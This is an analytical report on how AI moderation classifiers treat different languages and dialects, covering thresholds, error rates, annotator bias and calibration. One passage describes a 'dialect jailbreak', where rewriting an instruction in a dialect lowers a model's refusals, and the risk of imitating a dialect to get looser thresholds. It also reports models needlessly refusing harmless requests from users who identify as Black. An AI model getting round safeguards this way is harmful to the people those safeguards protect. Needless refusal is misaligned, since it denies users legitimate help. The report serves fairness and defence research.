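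Both egalitarians and supporters of priority have reason to object to that. When the company upgrades, it could lower the threshold for Arabic until the miss rate returns to 50%. The large model ranks Arabic content slightly better than the small one does, so this probably wouldn't cause more wrongful flags than before.

### Minimum standards for both errors

A company can protect the worst served more directly by setting a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate that every language must meet.

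Whether any threshold can meet both standards depends on how well the safeguard ranks messages. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the harmful and harmless curves must be at least

*z*(minimum recall) + *z*(1 − maximum false-positive rate)

standard deviations apart. Here *z*(*q*) is the number of standard deviations above the centre of a bell curve at which a share *q* of the curve lies below. With a minimum recall of 60% and a maximum false-positive rate of 2%, the distance is 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.3, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95. Language A, with a distance of 3, can meet both standards. Language B, with a distance of 2, can't meet them at any threshold.

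Showing that a safeguard meets the standards in a language takes a fairly large test. If the safeguard flagged none of 200 harmless messages, the company could only just conclude that its false-positive rate was below 2%. Given the margin of error, the safeguard would have to catch about 134 of 200 harmful messages, or 67%, for the company to conclude that its recall was at least 60%.

Minimum standards also leave room for inequality. A company with 95% recall in English and 60% in Amharic would meet the standard above. The company could instead require every language to reach, say, 80% of its English recall, but it could then make that target easier to meet by lowering English recall. A minimum that doesn't depend on English recall and rises on a published schedule avoids this. Publishing the standard before testing also makes it harder for a company to choose one that its current safeguard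 passes.

### When no threshold meets the standards

Where the safeguard can't meet the standards, a company can stop it from acting automatically and have people check what it flags. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. This would help in their data, because native speakers were far more accurate than the guard models in both Arabic and romanised Hindi.

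But reviewers can only remove hate that the safeguard flags. Suppose Arabic-speaking reviewers are right about 86% of both hateful and harmless sentences, in line with the annotators' average. If they checked everything that the large Qwen3Guard flagged in Arabic, wrongful removals of look-alikes would fall from 29% to 4%, but they would remove only 31% of the implicit hate. If they checked PolyGuard's flags instead, they would remove about 72% of the implicit hate, along with 10% of the look-alikes. PolyGuard would be the worse choice for automatic removal in Arabic if wrongful removals were the main concern, but it is the better filter for a review team, provided the company can pay for the extra work.

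The company can therefore set a low threshold in a poorly served language, as long as flagged posts stay up while they wait for review. It also needs ways to find harm that the safeguard misses, such as user reports and random samples of unflagged posts. Sabadin and colleagues warn platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a language the safeguard barely supports as evidence that no harm occurred.

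Switching off automatic action is harder to justify for requests for help with weapons, because a chatbot answers within seconds and one successful request could hurt many people. The company could instead send every request on the subject in that language to a weaker model until it has a better classifier, as Anthropic did with almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Speakers with legitimate questions would get worse answers until then, so the company should give them a date by which it will fix the classifier.

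## Dialects and mixed language, where the group is hard to identify

To apply any of these criteria, a company has to know which group each message belongs to and whether the message is really harmful. Dialects, mixed languages and non-standard spelling make both harder to tell.

A company that sets one threshold per language has no obvious threshold for a message that mixes several. Everyday conversation in Singapore can combine English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, according to *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a moderation classifier built for the country. Some experts told Shahid and colleagues that data-collection tools often mistake romanised or mixed text for English because it uses Latin letters. A threat in romanised Arabic could then get the English threshold and be missing from any audit of Arabic. Audits may not make up for this because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, most safety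 tests contain no mixed-language text. They also found that guard models performed close to chance in romanised Hindi.

Dialects rarely have clear boundaries. African American English is a set of varieties common among Black Americans, but many Black Americans don't use it, or use it only with some people, and some people who aren't Black do. A company could compare posts in the dialect with other posts, or Black users with white users, and the two comparisons might give different results.

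### The 2019 studies of African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for hate and abuse. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from census data and the locations of 60 million tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second classifier flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

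The gap was smaller when tweets were grouped by the author's race instead of by dialect. In a separate set of tweets, those in African American English were more than twice as likely to be labelled offensive or abusive. Among survey participants who reported their own race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely as tweets by white participants to be labelled offensive. Estimated dialect had a correlation of 0.21 with self-reported race, so it is a poor guide to the author's race.

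Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. In almost every comparison, the classifiers flagged the first group's tweets at a higher rate. One classifier labelled 17% of the first group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second's.

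These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. To reduce the effect of differences in vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets containing the same word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets containing the form of the n-word that many Black Americans use casually, one classifier labelled 58% of the first group's tweets as hate speech and 65% of the second's. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, another classifier labelled the first group's tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as the second's. The words that identify the dialect may also be words that classifiers associate with abuse, which could exaggerate the gaps.

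### When annotators mistake a dialect for abuse

Mistaken labels can distort error rates as well as calibration. If annotators mark harmless posts in a dialect as abusive, the evaluation counts a classifier's flags on those posts as correct.

Suppose a company tests its safeguard on 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect. Annotators label 200 posts abusive in each set. The standard English labels are correct, but 150 of the 200 dialect posts labelled abusive are harmless. In each set, the safeguard flags 160 of the posts labelled abusive and 16 of the other 800. Of the 160 dialect posts, 40 are abusive and 120 are harmless.

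| Measure | Standard English | Dialect, by the labels | Dialect, with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Precision | 91% | 91% | 23% |

Dialect speakers are seven times as likely to lose a harmless post, even though recall and false-positive rates are equal when measured against the labels. User burden would also look equal if each wrongful flag did the same harm, and scores fitted to these labels would look calibrated. The base rates in the labels match too, so the usual mathematical conflict between the criteria doesn't appear.

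Something similar may have happened in Sap and colleagues' data. Their first classifier agreed with the annotators on 94% of the African American English tweets and 88% of the white-aligned ones, so an auditor who compared accuracy would have thought it worked better for the dialect. Accuracy was probably higher for the dialect because annotators had labelled so many of its tweets offensive. If some of those labels were wrong, the 46.3% false-positive rate would also be too low.

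Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, linked such labels to annotators' beliefs. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English as very slightly more racist (0.09). In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A classifier trained on such labels can therefore miss abuse of Black people and flag their harmless posts.

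Hiring Black annotators may not be enough to fix this. Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect, but only 13% of participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. The paper recommends including annotators who speak the dialect or know that its typical words are not inherently toxic.

Another option is to tell annotators which dialect they are reading. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators without this information said that 42.5% of African American English tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when annotators were told the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*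 (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can strengthen annotators' biases.

Translation can also corrupt labels. According to a leaked document, Facebook gave English-speaking reviewers machine translations of borderline posts. Lien and Vishwanath (2025), in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, took four Mandarin phrases from the document and asked people whether each broke typical platform rules. Readers in Taiwan saw the originals, and readers in the United States saw Facebook's translations, one of which rendered a phrase meaning "You go die" as "Monkey".

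The Taiwanese readers were significantly more likely to object to that phrase and to an insult translated as "thief". The Americans were more likely to object to "Die loyal fans", the translation of a third phrase. Translation could therefore cause both misses and wrongful flags. The evidence is limited because the test had only four phrases and the participants weren't trained moderators. The two groups may also have disagreed for cultural reasons, and the researchers excluded 36% of the American respondents for objecting to clearly harmless posts.

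### Tests of newer systems

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves, remain a serious problem. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing such words. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the relevant community.

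WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every post that reclaimed the slur. On a scale of agreement with the community, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, no system scored above 0.3 across the three slurs, and nearly all scored below 0 on the n-word. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models.

Part of the disagreement may come from missing information. Chance and Chang used labels from annotators who were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the guard models received only the text. Even a perfect reader might be unable to tell whether some posts are friendly or hostile without knowing the author. WildGuard was also designed for conversations with chatbots. Most of the systems date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

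Results across Arabic dialects are more uneven. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. The best classifier they trained had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.85 in Moroccan Arabic and at least 0.95 in every other variety, including Algerian.

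The Algerian result probably overstates how well the classifier handles the dialect. All the harmless Algerian prompts in the dataset are about adult content and none of the harmful ones are, so a classifier could separate them by topic without understanding the dialect. The same is true of the Palestinian prompts. In Moroccan Arabic, harmless and harmful prompts share some topics, such as self-harm, which makes the test harder. But the Standard Arabic and Syrian prompts overlap too, and the classifier scored 0.96 on both, so it does seem to be worse at Moroccan Arabic.

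Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that the model did worse on Moroccan Arabic because the Arabic text in its original training contained too little from the Maghreb. The new dataset had more Moroccan examples than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones, so a shortage there doesn't explain the weaker results. Specifying the dialect in a model's input hardly helped. The best classifier's score stayed at 0.95, and one general-purpose model's fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

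A dialect can also make a chatbot less cautious. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to respond to text from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. Refusals fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, but rose when it was in standard English and the user said they were Black. Little in the prompts deserved a refusal, so the dialects mainly reduced needless refusals, although the answers were also more negative in tone.

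These studies show that slurs and some dialects still cause problems, but a dialect doesn't always make a model more cautious. None of them measures how often current guard models flag ordinary, harmless posts in African American English, so we can't tell from them whether the fivefold gap of 2019 has narrowed.

### A special threshold for dialect speakers

One possible remedy is to detect a dialect and apply a looser threshold to it. Suppose the general threshold wrongly flags 4% of dialect speakers' harmless posts and 1% of everyone else's, and a special threshold would flag 1% of the dialect posts. If software recognises the dialect 70% of the time, dialect speakers face a rate of

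0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%.

That is less than half the original rate but still almost twice what other users face. The average may hide further inequality. If the dialect detector always recognises 70% of speakers and never recognises the other 30%, most speakers get equal treatment and the rest get no benefit. The calculation also assumes that unrecognised posts are no more likely to be flagged than recognised ones, which may be wrong if the same words affect both the detector and the safeguard.

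The detector also mistakes other users' posts for the dialect. Suppose 5% of harmless posts are in the dialect, and the detector wrongly identifies 5% of the rest as dialect. Of 100,000 harmless posts, the looser threshold then applies to 3,500 that are in the dialect and 4,750 that aren't, so most of the posts treated more leniently are not the ones the company intended.

These mistakes would also distort an audit. Under the general threshold, the actual false-positive rates are 4% for dialect posts and 1% for the rest. An auditor who relied on the detector would find about 2.3% among posts it labelled as dialect and 1.05% among the rest, which would make the fourfold gap look roughly twofold.

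A looser threshold also catches less abuse. If the safeguard ranks messages in the dialect as well as it does in Language B from the earlier sections, lowering the false-positive rate from 4% to 1% cuts recall from 60% to 37%. If 70% of dialect messages are identified as dialect and get the looser threshold, average recall in the dialect would be about 44%.

Someone who doesn't speak the dialect could also imitate it to get the looser threshold. Haq and Saldías changed their models' behaviour by rewriting a single sentence of instruction, with help from a language model and without native speakers. They call the effect a "dialect jailbreak", but they didn't test requests for dangerous help, so the jailbreak may not work for someone who wants a weapon. The risk is still a good reason not to loosen thresholds for weapons requests based on dialect.

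A company could make a dialect harder to imitate by judging it from an account's whole history instead of one message, but the resulting profile may suggest the user's ethnicity, often wrongly. European data protection law tightly restricts processing personal data that reveals ethnic origin, and the EU's highest court has interpreted the protected categories to include sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. A dialect label on an account may therefore be legally riskier than a language label on a post.

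Treating groups differently can also be illegal in itself. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race in employment tests. That rule doesn't cover content moderation, but a company might still hesitate to adopt thresholds based on a dialect closely associated with race. Using one threshold for everyone can also be legally risky, because some discrimination laws restrict neutral rules that disadvantage one group without good reason.

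### Paired tests

A company can use a paired test to compare how a safeguard treats two dialects without knowing who wrote anything. The test uses sentences that have the same meaning in each dialect. Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, which is now being discontinued. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

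Suppose a company tests a safeguard on 500 pairs of harmless sentences, each with a dialect version and a standard version. The safeguard flags both versions in 10 pairs, only the dialect version in 20, and only the standard version in 5. The false-positive rate is therefore 6% for the dialect and 3% for the standard, and the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 1.9 points. With 500 unrelated sentences in each, it would be about 2.6 points. Pairs give a more precise estimate because they remove differences in subject matter.

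The two versions must mean the same thing, though. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a widely used set of paired tweets, for which crowdworkers rewrote African American English in standard English. The crowdworkers were also instructed to change the vocabulary and formality, so a model that treats the versions differently may be reacting to formality rather than dialect.

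A fairness measure that checks only for consistency can miss a safeguard that is equally inaccurate in every dialect. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) converted statements into 60 language varieties, mostly by machine, and asked three small language models to rate their toxicity. The models scored 96% on average for consistency between dialects, but they agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time.

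Even the 96% could hide unequal treatment, because Faisal and colleagues compared overall accuracy. If a model wrongly flags 10 harmless statements in one dialect and misses 10 harmful ones in another, its accuracy is the same in both. A company should therefore report wrongful flags and misses separately. It also needs some tests that don't rely on pairs, because some expressions, including many reclaimed slurs, have no real equivalent in the standard dialect.

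### Better labels and training data

People who know a dialect can correct mistaken labels, but they sometimes disagree. Chance and Chang therefore kept the share of annotators who considered each post derogatory instead of relying only on a majority vote.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a model can learn a false link between African American English and abuse even from perfect labels. It proposes training the classifier to disregard signs of the dialect. That may help when those signs are ordinary grammar and spelling, but a model that ignores dialect altogether could misread words whose meaning depends on it.

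A more direct approach is to train on the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that emotion detectors falsely detected anger and disgust more often in African American English. Further training on examples in the dialect made the results fairer without causing major errors on other text.

For Singlish, *LionGuard 2* reports that a small classifier built for Singapore had higher F1 scores than commercial and open systems across 17 datasets. F1 doesn't measure how many innocent people the classifier flags. Its predecessor, described in *LionGuard* (2024), was trained on 138,000 Singlish texts labelled by language models. Labelling this way is cheap, but if the models mislabel Singlish, the classifier learns their mistakes, and a test with labels from the same models wouldn't reveal them.

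Changing the written policy takes even less work, but it can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed to the policy for ShieldGemma, another open guard model, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to lower scores overall, not to an improved ability to distinguish the two kinds of post, even though scores fell more for reclaimed posts. They warn that the model may now miss more real abuse.

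### What each view can ask for when the group is unknown

Supporters of equal recall can ask a company to collect threats and insults with the same meaning in several dialects and to catch an equal share in each dialect. Targets of abuse should help choose the examples, because a threat translated from standard English may not resemble the threats people receive.

Equal false-positive rates can be tested with harmless pairs, and a low overall rate also gives a limited guarantee to any group, even one that nobody has identified:

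group's false-positive rate ≤ overall false-positive rate ÷ group's share of harmless posts.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of all harmless posts, its rate for a group that writes 10% of those posts can't exceed 5%, even if every wrongful flag falls on that group. For a group that writes 1% of harmless posts, the limit is 50%, which is almost no protection. Small dialects therefore still need separate tests.

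A company can reduce the burden on dialect speakers without guessing anyone's ethnicity by speeding up review for everyone. Suppose the false-positive rate is 4% for dialect speakers and 1% for others. Cutting the wait for review from a day to six hours would shrink the gap in lost visibility from 30 days per 1,000 harmless posts to 7.5, though dialect speakers would still lose four times as much as others. An appeal form could also let people explain what a phrase means or ask for a reviewer who knows their dialect.

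Those who want scores to mean the same for everyone can ask for calibration by features of the text, such as a reclaimed word, a romanised spelling or a switch between languages. Multicalibration can cover many overlapping combinations of these features, so a message needn't be assigned to just one group. But the features don't fully identify who is writing. Posts with a reclaimed slur might be harmful 30% of the time overall, but far less often when members of the group it targets write to one another. A safeguard that has only the text can't give those writers a lower score.

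## What changes when operators must set the thresholds

A forum's owner often knows things that a safeguard can't detect from a message, such as who wrote it and whether the writer and recipient are friends. This is a reason to let operators choose their own thresholds, as many providers do. But choosing a threshold for Somali also requires labelled Somali messages, which few operators have. The information needed to apply each fairness criterion is split between the operator and the provider, and there may be some that neither has.

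| To equalise | The operator needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Harmful messages in each language, labelled by people who read it | The provider, if anyone |
| False-positive rate | Ordinary messages from its own users, and someone to read the flagged ones | The operator has the messages but perhaps no reader |
| User burden | Review times, appeal results and penalties by language | The operator |
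| The meaning of a score | Labelled messages from its own traffic | Nobody, until the operator pays for them |

### What providers tell operators

OpenAI's moderation guide advises developers to use the model's yes-or-no flag for a first decision and to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block content. The guide is recent enough to use GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, but it has no advice on languages.

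OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model's average precision for each category of harm, from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. Its only sentence on languages reports that the model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages. The test results date from the model's release in September 2024.

OpenAI's launch post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), reports that the new model beat its predecessor in 98% of the languages tested. In nine languages, including Vietnamese and Indonesian, it beat the old model's result in English. The biggest gain was in Telugu, where performance rose 6.4-fold. If that refers to average precision, the measure in the post's chart, the old model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu, because the maximum is 1. The new model might be excellent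 there or still mediocre. Average precision also combines all thresholds, so it doesn't show an operator how many harmless Telugu messages the default flag catches.

OpenAI doesn't provide the cut-offs behind that flag, according to a reply in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on its developer forum. Other companies' products pass the flag on, including AISIX, a gateway between apps and AI models. Its setup guide, *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, instructs administrators to leave the category thresholds empty so that AISIX follows OpenAI's decision. An app owner who does this blocks Somali messages at cut-offs they have never seen, and they can't know whether OpenAI tested those cut-offs in Somali.

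Open guard models give operators more control and more chances to make mistakes. With Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, the operator supplies a written policy that defines harm. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that developers track prompt versions no better than model versions. The language of the policy can also affect the scores. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests on advice for refugees in which guard models gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. Operators may therefore have to test the language of their policy as well as the language of their users.

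Operators with written policies still need labels. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform OpenAI's own guard model, which works directly from a policy. An operator that can't afford labels in Somali may therefore start with a weaker safeguard and be unable to measure its performance.

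### When the provider changes or closes the model

A threshold fitted to one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Google's Jigsaw unit retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that one research team rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. An operator with a fixed threshold could have lost a similar share of its flags. If an update shifts scores by different amounts in different languages, it can also undo thresholds that an operator had matched across those languages.

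When OpenAI launched its current moderation model, it expected scores to be much more consistent across future versions, but its guide still warns operators that they may need to recalibrate.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that it won't offer direct migration support. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. It covered 18 languages, while Detoxify, the most used open alternative, covers seven.

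Operators who leave Perspective can reuse their labelled messages but not their thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one model isn't equivalent to 0.8 from another. An operator with 200 labelled Hindi messages can run them through the replacement and find a new threshold in an afternoon, while one that kept only the old threshold has to start again. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will help researchers compare old and new tools. They advise new projects to use open models with clear version numbers, since nobody can change those remotely. Operators still have to update these models as slurs and coded phrases change, but they can choose when to update and test the new version first.

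### What operators know better

Providers can't know how much harm each kind of error does in every product. Suppose two operators use the same safeguard in Arabic. One runs a messaging app for schools and thinks a missed threat is 19 times as bad as a wrongful flag, so it should act when the chance of harm reaches 5%. The other hosts testimony from a war and thinks a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, so it should act only when the chance reaches 80%. Any single threshold the provider set for Arabic would serve at least one of them badly.

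Operators can also measure their own base rates, which providers can't do from a test set. If the provider has published recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) at some threshold, the operator can even get a rough estimate without labels:

base rate = (share of messages flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

If a safeguard with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.74% of an operator's messages, the estimated base rate of harmful messages is 1%. When harm is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate on this operator's traffic is 1.5%, the same calculation gives 0.3%.

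Operators are closer to users than providers are, but they don't always know more about the users' language. A company in California that runs an app in Addis Ababa may know no more about Amharic insults than its provider does.

### One threshold for sixteen languages

Vangala and Vangala tested what happens when an operator sets one threshold for all its languages. They trained one simple classifier to sort news in 16 languages spoken in Africa into seven topics, and another to label tweets in 12 languages as positive, negative or neutral. Both classifiers look at words and short strings of letters. Each took less than four minutes to train on one processor core, so a small organisation could afford them. These tasks are easier to study than harm detection because every category is common.

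The system had to decide which items to label automatically and which to send to a person. Vangala and Vangala set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to limit how often the system is wrong. For the news topics, with a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. The operator takes labelled articles that the model hasn't trained on. For each, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave the correct topic. The result is close to 0 when the model was confidently right and close to 1 when it was badly wrong.
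2. The operator sorts these results from smallest to largest and picks the one at position 0.9 × (number of articles + 1), rounded up. With 100 articles, that is the 91st. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For each new article, the system lists every topic with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.
4. If the list contains exactly one topic, the system assigns it. If it contains several or none, a person decides.

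If new articles resemble the labelled ones, the list will include the correct topic for at least 90% of them. This share is called the coverage. An automatic label can be wrong only when the correct topic is missing from the list, so at most 10% of all articles get a wrong automatic label.

When the researchers set a single threshold using the labelled articles from every language, coverage was 90% overall, as intended, but 77.5% in Somali. The languages with the most examples and the most confident predictions had largely determined the threshold. Giving each language its own threshold brought coverage to between 89% and 91% in every language. The next table shows five of the languages, and its last column gives the share of articles that went to a person under these separate thresholds.

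| Language | Coverage with the pooled threshold | Sent to a person with the language's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

With the pooled threshold, only 9.5% of Somali articles went to a person, and 79.5% of the automatic labels were correct. With a Somali threshold, 94.4% were correct. In 1,000 Somali articles, that means

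| | Pooled threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct automatic labels | 719 | 539 |
| Wrong automatic labels | 186 | 32 |
| Sent to a person | 95 | 429 |

The correction adds 334 articles to the review queue and prevents 154 wrong labels, or about one for every two extra reviews. This is worthwhile if the operator has reviewers who read Somali, but otherwise the 429 articles may just wait in the queue.

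With separate thresholds, the share of news sent to a person across all 16 languages rose from 6.6% to 10.1%. For tweets it fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.4%, because reviewers had been checking tweets in languages that the model handled well. The tweet classifier was much less accurate than the news classifier, and under these thresholds about 85% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga needed a person, compared with 35% in Igbo.

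The pooled threshold failed worst in languages the model had never been trained on. Under it, the model automatically labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets, and those labels were right about a third of the time, about as often as random guesses among three options would be. When each language had its own threshold, at least 95% of tweets in both went to a person, which is roughly what a careful operator would want. An operator that watched only its 90% average would not have noticed the pooled threshold's failure in these languages.

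Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 labelled items per language. With 20, coverage was right on average but varied between samples with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. That fell to about 3 points with 100 items and 2 with 200. The labelled items should come from the operator's own traffic, as the drop in coverage for Moroccan Arabic showed in an earlier section.

### Why rare harm needs more labels

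An operator couldn't use the same guarantee for harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, a safeguard that labels every message harmless misses all the harmful ones but is wrong only 1% of the time, so it easily meets a 10% limit on errors.

The operator can apply the method to harmless messages alone. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold just above the score at the chosen position, so that few harmless messages can cross it. A false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 harmless messages, and with exactly 99, the threshold goes just above the highest score. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

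Operators may well need a rate as low as 0.1%, because when harm is rare, even a 1% rate can make most flags wrong.

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the samples that the operator might have drawn. With 999 harmless messages, there is still about a 37% chance that the chosen threshold wrongly flags more than 0.1%. To be 95% confident that it doesn't, the operator needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no wrongful flag among them, because

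0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 5%.

A safeguard with a true error rate of 0.1% would process 3,000 messages without a mistake only one time in 20. Testing that many messages in each of 15 languages would require 45,000 labels, not counting any for harmful messages. At the 50 to 55 seconds per item that Meta's moderators in Kenya described, reading them would take more than 600 hours.

Even a good safeguard will often fail this test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of wrongly flagging none of 3,000 messages. An operator that expects a few wrongful flags has to plan a larger test, with about 4,700 messages to allow for one.

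### A cheaper way to count wrongful flags

Operators can avoid much of this cost because they have live traffic. When harm is rare, nearly all messages are harmless, so an operator can estimate the false-positive rate by reading only the flagged messages.

Suppose a safeguard screens 30,000 Somali messages and flags 90. A Somali speaker reads those 90 and finds 60 harmful and 30 harmless. The false-positive rate is 30 out of slightly fewer than 30,000 harmless messages, or about 0.1%. The number of harmful messages the safeguard missed hardly affects this rate, but it greatly affects recall, which is 86% if the safeguard missed 10 and 17% if it missed 300.

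Measuring recall requires finding the harmful messages that were missed. At a base rate of 0.3%, a random sample would need about 67,000 messages to include 200 harmful ones. Individual operators are well placed to measure wrongful flags in their own traffic, but providers or groups of operators are better placed to measure recall because they can collect harmful messages from many places or pay native speakers to write them.

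This shortcut works only where there is enough traffic. An app with 50 Somali messages a day would need 60 days to see 3,000 of them. An operator also needs about 200 labels to calibrate a language, whether it has 50 speakers or 5 million, so labeling costs the most per user for the smallest groups. An operator that spends money where most of its users are will leave those groups on the English default.

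Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, argue for giving funding priority to communities that are both vulnerable, for example because of a conflict, and badly served by a platform they rely on. They oppose allocating money by number of users. For platforms with modest budgets, they suggest short labelling drives with local speakers. Getting 200 labels from such a drive would be enough for the calibration that Vangala and Vangala recommend, but far too few to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

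### How providers and operators could share the work

If 50 operators each tested the same safeguard in 15 languages, together they would label more than two million harmless messages. Much of this work would be repeated, because operators with similar kinds of messages should get similar results for how well the model ranks Tamil messages and whether it tends to score them low. Base rates and the harm done by errors do differ between operators.

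A provider could therefore publish operating points for each language. The next table shows what an operator could work out from three published points without labelling anything. It uses Language B from the section on the mathematics, with a base rate of 1%, and gives counts for 100,000 messages.

| Published operating point | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Does the least damage of the three if a miss is |
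|---|---|---|---|
| 37% recall, 1% false positives | 630 | 990 | less than 13 times as bad as a wrongful flag |
| 60% recall, 4% false positives | 400 | 3,960 | 13 to 35 times as bad |
| 75% recall, 9.2% false positives | 250 | 9,140 | more than 35 times as bad |

Each operator would still decide what it owed its users, but the published false-positive rate would tell it about how often its threshold would flag harmless text. It should check that rate against its own flags, since its users may write about war or use slang that the provider's test left out.

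Publishing these figures poses a security risk, because a table of recall by language would show anyone seeking help with a weapon which language has the lowest recall. The risk is smaller for ordinary abuse, where the sender can't choose the language as freely. For dangerous requests, a provider could share the figures only with operators it has vetted.

Most operators won't study a table, so default thresholds probably matter more. A provider that knows its Tamil scores run low could ship a lower default for Tamil. In an untested language, the safest default for ordinary moderation would be to send flagged content to a person and remove nothing automatically. These defaults depend on software recognising the language first, and Vangala and Vangala note that such software is weaker in low-resource languages.

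Common test sets would let operators compare providers. Pakzad's project wrote 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers from a volunteer translation network judged the chatbots' answers, and the project published the results as open data on terms it had agreed with them. A test like this costs far less to reuse than to create. But good results mean little if a provider has trained on the test, which it can do when the test is public, so someone independent would have to keep part of it private. Hartmann and colleagues point to MLCommons, a non-profit industry body that took over the testing platform Dynabench from Meta in 2022, as a model for running shared infrastructure.

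The choice of headline measure would matter too. Mukherjee and Mathew propose one based on equalized odds, which compares a language's recall and false-positive rate with those for English and reports whichever ratio is further from equality. With the same false-positive rate as Language A, Language B would score 37/75, or 0.49. With the same recall as A, it would score 1/9.2, or 0.11. An operator that wanted a good score would therefore match the false-positive rates and leave more abuse in place. Mukherjee and Mathew don't defend that choice, and they offer the ratio only as a rough guide.

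Operators could also pool their labels, which would help most in small languages. If 300 apps each have 50 Somali users, together they have 15,000. But operators may disagree about whether a message is harassment or banter, and a label of "harmful" records only one operator's judgment. Labels that describe the message, such as "threat" or "slur used between friends", would be more useful because each operator could apply its own rules. Sharing private messages also exposes the people who wrote them. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this in their release by publishing record identifiers and scores without the texts, but new labels for live messages are of little use to another operator without the text.

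### OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier

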